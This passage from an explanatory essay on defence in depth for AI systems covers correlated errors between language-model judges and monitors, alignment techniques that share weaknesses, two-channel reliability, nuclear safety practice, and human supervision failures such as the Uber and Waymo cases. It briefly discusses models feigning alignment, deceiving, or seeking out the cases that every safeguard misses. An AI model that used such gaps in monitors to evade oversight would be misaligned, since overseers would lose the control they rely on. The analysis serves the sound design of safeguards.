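Language models also share errors, which limits how well one can check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Its data covered more than 350 models, and the rate reached 60% on some benchmarks. With three wrong options, random mistakes would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Some of this agreement may be unavoidable, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, but it limits checking whatever its cause.

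Newer tests have found even closer agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting offered no way to tell which one.

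*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random errors from shared ones. Fifteen small models made back-of-the-envelope estimates of quantities. Once each model's average error on a question was subtracted, the errors left in its repeated answers were essentially unrelated, so averaging those answers removes the random part. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Consulting a different model therefore reduces systematic errors much less than repeated sampling reduces random ones.

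*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a similar correlation for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training did not lower it. But the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for both models in a pair. Two models that answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The 0.77 figure overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, though it's hard to say by how much.

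The most useful measurement for monitoring comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and calculated

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

where k is the number of judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

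The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. The best single judge clearly beat the panel on two other sets of sentences. Choosing one judge from each developer did not help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

Many of these sentences are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most people isn't always wrong, but ambiguity can't explain the whole result. Nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate task with definite answers. Groups of ten people were worth between four and six votes, although Kohli estimated this by drawing labels from the pooled human answers rather than following actual groups.

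A panel can still be useful if the system doesn't have to follow the majority. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. A system that acted only on unanimous verdicts would be wrong on 9% of them, compared with 28% for one that followed the majority, but it would have to pass the other 68% of items to a fallback or a person. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong, with an expected error rate of about 0.02%.

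### What a second AI monitor adds

The same kind of correlation determines how much a second monitor reduces the miss rate. If two monitors each miss a share p of failures and their misses have correlation r, then

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose r is 0.39, as it was on average between Kohli's judges.

| Each monitor misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with correlation 0.39 |
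|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

In both rows the second monitor cuts the miss rate by roughly half. If the monitors missed failures independently, it would cut the rate by a factor of 10 in the first row and 100 in the second, so the independence calculation is further off for better monitors. Halving the miss rate may still be worthwhile, though the second monitor will also add false alarms. Monitors may not be correlated to the same degree as judges of sentences. Developers can measure the correlation by running both monitors on the same set of known failures and counting how many they both miss. The result will probably be too optimistic for unknown failures, for the same reasons as with a single monitor.

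A monitor can also share errors with the model it checks. If the monitor answers the same question and raises an alarm when the two answers differ, it will miss every case where both give the same wrong answer. When two models both get a question about Colombian law wrong, they give the same wrong answer most of the time. A check that uses different information, such as a bank balance or a laser measurement, doesn't depend on what the two models learned in training.

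### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai also ask whether alignment techniques fail together. Some AI companies now describe their safety work as defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection. Dung and Mai judged from the literature which of seven conditions might cause each of seven techniques to fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings, a variant uses an AI model's ratings, and weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three share five of the seven weaknesses. They may fail if capabilities advance too far or too suddenly, or if the model learns early in training to feign good behaviour. They don't prevent narrow training, for example on insecure code, from causing harmful behaviour more broadly. They also depend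 on answers being easier to judge than to produce, and on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. Using all three would give much less protection than three layers that fail independently.

Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which Dung and Mai think could expose a model that feigns good behaviour. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations. They think it could avoid four of debate's weaknesses but could not withstand a model that deceives early. The only clear weakness the two techniques share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI avoids that problem. It is a proposal for systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals, and it would probably be less capable than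 its competitors.

This is a reasonable way to choose what to study next, but it can't provide a probability for the ten-layer calculation. Two techniques may share a weakness and still fail in different cases, as the programs with the cosine mistake usually did. The table's entries are judgements, and some are inconsistent. Iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into parts for AI systems, is marked as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and other controls around a model. They expect these controls to be a promising addition because they work so differently from the techniques in the table. Safeguards also don't fail independently if a model acts against them, since it may seek out the cases that all of them miss.

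### Pairing a complex component with a very simple one

Engineers who can't assume that two safeguards fail independently can try to measure the overlap between them or allow for it, as reactor engineers do with a number called the beta factor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers another approach for systems in which either of two channels can bring the system to a safe state. One channel is complex and certainly contains faults, so engineers can claim only that it fails rarely. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail.

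The claim about the complex channel is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the system needs it. The claim about the simple channel is the probability that it is not perfect. The result is

P(system fails on demand) ≤ P(complex channel fails on demand) × P(simple channel is not perfect)

If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails. If it is imperfect, then in the worst case it fails every time the complex channel does, so the system fails exactly as often as the complex channel. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the product of the probability that the simple channel is imperfect and the probability that the complex channel fails.

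Multiplying is legitimate here because whether a channel is perfect does not depend on the input. In an ordinary pair, a hard input can make both channels fail, and the variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula measures this effect. Littlewood and Povyakalo point out in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* that no such product is available for two channels that are both certain to be fallible.

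Model B from the opening example fails on 1 task in 1,000, in ways that nobody can foresee. If engineers are 99% sure that a simple safeguard is perfect, the chance of harm on a task is at most 1 in 100,000, the same as for Model A's system. To calculate this, they don't need to know how Model B fails, only how often, which they still have to establish by testing. But the figure is an average over the engineers' uncertainty. They think there is a 99% chance that the safeguard stops every failure, and a 1% chance that the system does harm on as many as 1 task in 1,000.

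The doubts about the two channels can also be linked. Suppose both follow the same specification, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious error. With the error, the complex channel fails 1 time in 10 and the simple one is imperfect. Without it, the complex channel fails 1 time in 1,000 and the simple one is perfect. The complex channel then fails about 1 time in 500 on average, and multiplying that by the 1% chance that the simple channel is imperfect suggests a limit of 1 in 50,000. But the system could fail as often as 1 time in 1,000, because the error affects both channels at once. Multiplying the two numbers is safe only if the engineers treat them as known or have separate grounds for believing each. Littlewood and Povyakalo's paper deals with how to reason cautiously when neither condition holds.

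This argument supports runtime assurance with a small, thoroughly checked monitor and fallback, but it doesn't support counting a second neural network as added protection. A language model that judges outputs makes mistakes on ordinary tests, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the limit on the whole system's failure rate is just the first model's failure rate. A simple channel has to prevent the hazard every time, not just follow its own rule correctly, so the argument also excludes the emergency braking that Terrosi and colleagues tested, which was simple but did not prevent every crash.

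Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, stress that the two channels' probabilities can be multiplied only in special cases, where the second channel is simple enough that it may be perfect. They also extend the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel. For AI agents, a cap on refunds or a block on deleting any database that lacks a tested backup might be simple enough, if the agent cannot bypass it. A rule against bad advice could hardly be that simple, because nobody can write down exactly what it has to detect.

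## Nuclear practice: layers that assume the earlier ones have failed

Few safeguards are simple enough to be perfect, so engineers also need a plan for when safeguards fail. In the nuclear industry, that plan is called defence in depth. Engineers design each layer between the radioactive material and the public assuming that the earlier layers have failed.

### The five levels

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out the standard version of this approach. The IAEA still used the report's five levels in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

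| Level | Purpose | Main means | What its designers assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation | Nothing has gone wrong yet |
| 2 | Detect failures and return the plant to normal | Control systems, automatic limits, inspections | Something has failed despite good design |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling and other safety systems | Level 2 did not restore normal operation |
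| 4 | Stop a severe accident from getting worse and protect the containment building | Extra equipment, trained staff using whatever still works | The safety systems have failed, or the accident is worse than designers planned for |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls | Radioactive material has escaped |

INSAG-10 has rules against using later levels as an excuse to neglect earlier ones. Operators may not keep running a plant with one element of protection missing just because others remain, or use level 4 to excuse weaknesses in the design. Having several levels also doesn't remove the need to find the root cause of each incident, especially one that could have affected more than one level. Developers of AI models can't always find the root cause of a failure, but they can still find out which safeguards it got past.

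For some failures, independent levels are impossible. If the steel vessel around the reactor core suddenly broke apart, no later level could be relied on to contain the accident. Engineers therefore put several precautions into level 1, such as careful choice of materials, regular inspections and extra safety margins.

### Preventing an accident and limiting its damage

The first three levels mainly make a severe accident less likely, while the last two mainly limit its consequences. The IAEA gives priority to prevention because a plant behaves less predictably once it leaves normal conditions. In the harm formula for Models A and B, prevention lowers the failure rate or the miss rate, and limiting the consequences reduces the damage from each missed failure.

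At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, prevention failed but the containment building worked. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators believed the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building, a thick concrete shell with a steel lining, kept in nearly all the radioactive material. Some radioactive gas escaped by other routes, but the average dose to people nearby was far below a year's natural background radiation.

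Hours into the accident, hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the building and raised the pressure to about half of what its designers had allowed for. They had sized the building mainly for steam from a broken pipe, but its walls could withstand the same pressure from burning hydrogen. The building therefore protected people from an accident that its designers had not fully foreseen.

The accident also changed operators' instructions. Traditionally, operators had to work out which accident was happening and then follow the procedure for it. With newer procedures, they respond to symptoms, such as a falling water level, whatever the cause. The IAEA recommends combining the two. Procedures based on symptoms still depend on correct readings, however, and some of the readings at Three Mile Island were misleading.

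### The design basis and what lies beyond it

A plant's design basis is the set of accidents that its designers must show it can withstand. They can't analyse every accident, so they group similar ones and study the cases that put the greatest load on the plant, using pessimistic assumptions. If the emergency cooling can cope with the sudden break of the largest pipe, it should also cope with many smaller leaks, including those whose causes nobody has considered.

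*Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines beyond-design-basis accidents as those that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. The boundary of the design basis therefore depends on a prediction, which can be wrong.

It was wrong at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, so the early defences worked. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, which its owner had assessed for waves of about 6 metres. The water disabled the seawater pumps, most of the generators, much of the equipment that distributes power and some of the backup batteries. Two of the generators survived but were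 useless because the flood had destroyed the switchgear that connected them, and all three reactors melted down.

INSAG-10 warned 15 years before the Fukushima accident that a fire, flood or earthquake could both start an accident and disable the means of dealing with it. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017) conclude in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* that Fukushima confirmed the merits of defence in depth. They work for the French reactor operator EDF, so they are not neutral, but the accident supports the principle of planning for earlier levels to fail. It gives much less support to relying on the number of levels a plant has, since one flood defeated several of them.

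After Fukushima, US plants bought portable pumps, generators and hoses and stored them where floods and earthquakes should not damage them. Two regional centres can deliver more equipment to any US plant within about a day. Engineers can choose this equipment without predicting the accident, because in nearly every severe accident the fuel needs cooling, which takes water and usually power. INSAG-10 had already suggested using any available source of fresh water.

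Portable equipment still has to arrive in time, and staff need a way to connect it. Workers at Fukushima pumped in water with fire engines, but too late to prevent melting, partly because high pressure inside the reactors had kept the water out. US plants have therefore installed connection points, and their staff practise using them.

### The beta factor

Engineers often allow for shared failures with a number called the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicates. They usually apply it to trains, meaning complete sets of safety equipment such as a pump with its own power supply. If each of two trains fails with probability p when needed, then

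P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose each train fails once in 1,000 demands (p = 0.001) and 10% of failures are shared.

- Shared failures: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- Coincidences: (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00000081

The two trains fail together about once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, this would happen once in a million demands. Under this simple model, a third identical train hardly helps, because a shared failure disables all three. Reducing the shared portion from 10% to 1% would cut joint failures to about one in 91,000 demands.

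The formula gives almost the same result as the one for two AI monitors with correlated misses, with β in place of the correlation. Engineers estimate β from past failures and their own judgement, so the estimate may leave out a shared cause that has never occurred. β can also be far too low for a particular event. If a flood reaches both trains, the chance that they fail together may be close to 1, however low the average is over ordinary demands.

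For two copies of the same software with the same inputs, β is also close to 1, because both copies contain the same mistakes. Duplicating a pump, by contrast, does protect against random wear.

### Software in reactor protection systems

A reactor's protection system shuts it down or starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a limit. US rules require designers to limit the connections between this system and those that run the plant normally. Otherwise a single fault could both push the reactor into a dangerous state and prevent the response. An AI monitor that relies on the agent's account of its own actions has the same weakness.

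Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also limits how reliable an operator may claim software to be. Under ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the best claim for a single computer-based safety system is a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000. Without a strong justification, the operator can claim only a failure probability of about 3 in 10. To justify a better figure, the operator must show that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent specialists examined the finished system. The limit reflects what current methods can demonstrate, and ONR accepts that better methods could justify a stronger claim.

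ONR also warns inspectors about operators who combine several weak computer-based systems to claim a large reduction in risk. Five systems that each fail 3 times in 10 would all fail at once only about 1 time in 400 if their failures were independent. But ONR's guidance is to credit such systems with a combined failure rate no better than about 1 in 10, because it is hard to tell whether their software would fail together. A developer who stacks several AI filters would do well to apply the same rule until tests show how often the filters miss the same failures.

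Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in England, has two protection systems. Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, explain that each has four channels and acts when two of them call for it. A single faulty channel therefore can't block a shutdown or trigger one by mistake. The primary system uses computers and covers all the faults in the design basis. The secondary system does not use computers, and a minister told the UK Parliament that it was to cover the "less unlikely" faults (Hansard, 1989).

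The two systems together had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. ONR gives typical figures of 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary, which multiply to that target. Multiplying them was acceptable only because the secondary system was simple hardware. ONR considers it an open question whether engineers can ever do the same for two complex computer systems, and it still usually requires a simple hardware backup where reliability must be very high.

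Even at Sizewell B, multiplying the two systems' failure rates was accurate only if very few failures had a shared cause. If 1% of the secondary system's failures coincided with a primary failure from the same cause, both systems would fail together about once in a million demands, ten times the target rate. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, report that assumed rates of shared failure, not random breakdowns, limited the reliability the engineers could claim for each system.

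The NRC treats a shared failure caused by a hidden software defect as beyond the design basis. Traditional methods can't predict how likely such a failure is, but engineers can assume that it happens during an accident and work out whether the rest of the plant would cope. They may use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones that the design basis would require.

The current policy, from 2023, has four points. Applicants must look for vulnerabilities to shared failures, analyse each one, and show that they can prevent it or limit its effects, or that it adds little risk. If they can't, they must provide a different way to do the job, one that the same defect is unlikely to disable. The fourth point requires separate displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative.

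The option of showing that a failure adds little risk was new. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners on behalf of NRC staff to allow such arguments, even if they left a plant with no separate automatic backup. This makes sense where a failure would do little damage, but where the damage would be serious, the argument depends on how often the software is estimated to fail, which is the number engineers have most trouble establishing.

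US policy is still becoming more permissive. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules that would base more decisions on estimated risk. A November draft of its guidance on licensing digital upgrades, still open for comment, would remove wording that seemed to stop operators from making digital changes to protection systems without the NRC's prior approval. *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) notes that the draft also clarifies that operators should use the guidance to address shared software failures.

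### What nuclear regulators say about AI

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and its British and US counterparts, ONR and NRC, applied these ideas to AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper says that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, so confidence in the system may have to come from its architecture. The regulators suggest pairing AI with the simplest possible technology "to prevent unknown failures from causing harm", and using conventional systems to limit what the AI can output, much as runtime assurance does.

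The regulators also say that developers should understand how an AI system can fail. Developers can do this and still plan for unknown failures if they know which parts of the plant the AI can affect, even if they don't know why it might go wrong. They could easily miss some of these effects. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system that analyses maintenance data recommends less maintenance on the turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and because each stop can force the reactor to shut down, the protection system is needed more often. If it is needed three times as often and is no more reliable than before, it will also fail three times as often, even though the AI isn't connected to it.

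CNSC, ONR and NRC would tolerate AI failures where the stakes are low or the benefit is clearly greater, as with a robot that handles hazardous material in a sealed box so that workers don't have to. Where failure would be severe and no conventional system could intervene, they think AI would be very hard to justify. They also warn that several reactor sites could use the same AI system and so share its failures.

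The paper sets no requirements. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) calls it the first set of AI principles that nuclear regulators from different countries have produced together. That same month, the NRC held a workshop on how its existing rules apply to AI, to prepare for future safety reviews (*Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). The NRC later announced another workshop on advances in AI and their use in nuclear safety. The IAEA has also published a report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*.

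### How much depends on reactor physics

Much of this practice works because engineers understand what a reactor must do to stay safe. The NRC lists five critical safety functions for the reactors now operating in the US: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, closing off the containment, and keeping the containment intact. Instruments can measure most of what matters for these functions. Nobody has a comparably short list of safety functions for an AI agent that writes software or gives advice.

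Reactors also have a known shutdown state. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still produces about 7% of its full-power heat immediately afterwards and about 0.5% a day later. The reactors that melted at Fukushima had shut down successfully but then lost cooling. Shutdown is safe only with continued cooling, but engineers can calculate how much cooling the fuel will need and for how long. An AI agent that stops halfway through a task, however, may leave a problem that nobody has analysed in advance.

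AI failures can also leave people less time to respond. According to the IAEA, most severe reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the plant's condition and restore some equipment. An AI agent can delete a database or send thousands of emails in seconds.

Other parts of the practice don't depend on physics. The developers of an agent that manages a company's customer database can train it well (level 1), monitor its actions (level 2) and use a gate to block dangerous commands (level 3). If the gate fails, staff can restore the data from a tested backup (level 4), then warn any customers already harmed and correct the errors (level 5). But if the agent can obtain an administrator's password that controls the monitor, the gate and the backup, one mistake could disable three levels, much as the flood did at Fukushima. Keeping the backup under a separate account would leave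 level 4 working.

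## Human supervision of a system that rarely fails

Nuclear plants train staff for severe accidents partly because people can sometimes cope with events that no designer planned for. Many AI systems rely on people for the same reason. For example, a safety driver may watch the road from a self-driving test car, or a programmer may approve each change a coding agent proposes.

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, act before the harm happens, and have the skill to take over. Missing any one of these steps is enough to let the failure through, so

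share of failures stopped = P(notice) × P(understand) × P(decide correctly) × P(act in time) × P(take over skilfully)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A supervisor who manages each step 95% of the time stops only 77% of failures. Model B, from the opening example, needed safeguards that miss fewer than 1 failure in 100. A supervisor who was its only safeguard would have to succeed at each step about 99.8% of the time.

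### How automation makes the supervisor's job harder

Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how this affects the operators of industrial plants and aircraft.

The first difficulty is noticing a failure. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies that found even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously.

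Operators need time to understand what a process is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system hasn't had that time to prepare.

Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at running the system manually. Yet operators take over only when something is wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

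### Why fewer failures can mean a higher miss rate

Later research called the monitoring problem automation complacency, which means that people check an automated system less carefully than they should. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed this research after a fatal crash in 2018. Researchers had found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People were less complacent in simple tasks and worse at detecting failures when the automation rarely failed.

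A safer model can therefore raise its supervisor's miss rate. This complacency matters most where supervision used to work well. Suppose Model A fails on 1 task in 100 and its supervisor misses 5% of those failures, while Model B fails a tenth as often. B would do a tenth as much harm as A if its supervisor also missed 5%, 60% as much if the miss rate rose to 30%, and more than A if it rose above 50%. But if A's supervisor missed 20% of failures, B would do half as much harm as A even with no supervisor.

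Ordinary experience does little to correct overreliance on a system that rarely fails. Someone who has checked 100 outputs from Model B has a 90% chance of having seen no failures. With a model that failed a tenth as often, the chance would be 99%, so 100 clean outputs hardly distinguish the two. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap that develops when people's reliance on a system grows with each good experience, faster than the evidence justifies, and severe failures are too rare to bring it back down. The paper is a perspective piece and illustrates this with a schematic curve rather than measurements, but the arithmetic above supports its argument.

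Reviewers also get less practice at spotting failures when failures are rare. A reviewer who checks 100 tasks a day sees about one failure a day from Model A and one every two working weeks from Model B. If B's failures also differ from one another, the reviewer may never see the same kind twice.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was in the driver's seat. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly.

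The software predicted an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the maximum braking Uber allowed could not prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to apply emergency braking if that would only make a crash less severe. The design relied on the operator to take over. The operator, who was streaming a television programme on a phone, had looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking, enough to avoid the collision.

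Some of the evidence points to one person's misconduct, since the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, less than Bainbridge's half hour, and the operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for having no effective measures against it.

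Uber had been removing the other safeguards, which made safety depend more on a single person's attention. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it, and had held back its software's braking in emergencies to reduce false alarms. Five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators in each car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

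When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking active and put a second operator back in the car. A new camera system warned operators who looked away from the road for several seconds and reported them to a supervisor. Uber also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. The NTSB said that the second operator and the camera began to address the failures of oversight. The restored braking is probably the more dependable change because it works without anyone's attention, while a camera can detect where operators are looking but not whether they are taking anything in.

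### The sudden handover on Air France 447

The pilots of Air France flight 447 knew at once that the automation had stopped, but they failed at the later steps. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were left in control.

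The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the speed displays agreed again, so the original fault had passed. But the crew never recognised the stall, and neither did the captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours and returned after a minute and a half. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

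The instruments made the situation harder to understand. Deep in the stall, the speed readings became invalid again and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

The French investigators believed that startle and emotional shock at the autopilot's disconnection explained the pilots' excessive control movements, according to a quotation published by Flight Safety Foundation. FlightGlobal reports that they also said a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude had made the problem worse. The autopilot flew the aircraft while flying was easy, so the pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, and then it disconnected in the hardest conditions, leaving them no time to prepare. Bainbridge had described this combination 26 years earlier.

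An AI agent that stops and asks for help when it is confused creates a similar handover. The person who takes over may have to work out what the agent did over the past hour, and may not have done the task by hand for months. A good handover would at least include a record of recent actions and leave the system in a state where it can wait while the person catches up.

### People who approve what an AI produces

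Approving AI output one item at a time is easier than being a safety driver in one respect, because the system waits for an answer. But reviewers can still approve items without checking them. Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and adding explanations did not reliably help. They warn that a company can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to reject anything.

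They propose that reviewers of important decisions write a justification in their own words, and that high-risk actions require confirmation through an independent channel. The second proposal looks stronger, because a written justification has the same weakness as Bainbridge's log of readings. People can learn to write acceptable sentences without thinking about the case, or ask an AI model to write them.

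Time is the easiest constraint to measure. If a careful check of a code change takes 5 minutes, one reviewer can do 96 in an eight-hour day. If agents submit 960 changes a day, the reviewer has 30 seconds for each, and most will get only a glance, even if company policy requires careful checks.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, raise this issue for AI companies that let coding agents change the companies' own software. They analysed a generic company, based on what developers and regulators have published, and asked where its controls could fail even if every part worked as intended. They question both the number of changes for each reviewer and a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acts every 10 seconds would take 180 actions before anyone heard about the first, so even a correct decision to stop it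 could come too late.

Carlucci and colleagues also found a gap at the decision step. The published documents name someone who can expand a model's use inside the company, but nobody who can restrict it. They note that such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. If nobody has that power, a reviewer who notices a problem may lose hours looking for someone who can act on it.

### The San Francisco blackout

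Remote staff at Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the US, advise the cars on request instead of watching them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car sends a question when its software is uncertain, and the software decides whether to follow the remote assistant's answer. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

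This arrangement avoids the vigilance problem because nobody has to watch a car continuously while it drives well. But it does not help when a car makes a mistake with high confidence, because the car then does not request assistance. Remote assistants also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information, although Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice.

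The arrangement also works only if requests arrive at a rate the staff can handle. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but a car would sometimes request an assistant's confirmation that it was safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller.

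This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that from about noon its cars handled the first dark signals without notable problems. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

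Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and that in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that same day.

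The successes did not prevent serious disruption. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency managers could not get through to the company. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive.

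Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connections, but Waymo later attributed the delays to the surge of requests. This is the company's own account, but it fits the timing, since the trouble started hours after the lights went out. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

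Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, pointed out to Axios that California loses power all the time. Waymo had a sensible rule for dark traffic lights, but it had not prepared for hundreds of cars needing the same kind of help at once. The blackout was a common cause of failure, like the flood at Fukushima, because it affected both the cars' need for help and the staff's ability to give it.

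### How a small number of questions becomes a backlog

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars, about as many as Waymo then had in San Francisco, each send one request for help every 10 hours. That makes 100 requests an hour. If the staff can answer 300 an hour, they can handle three times the normal load.

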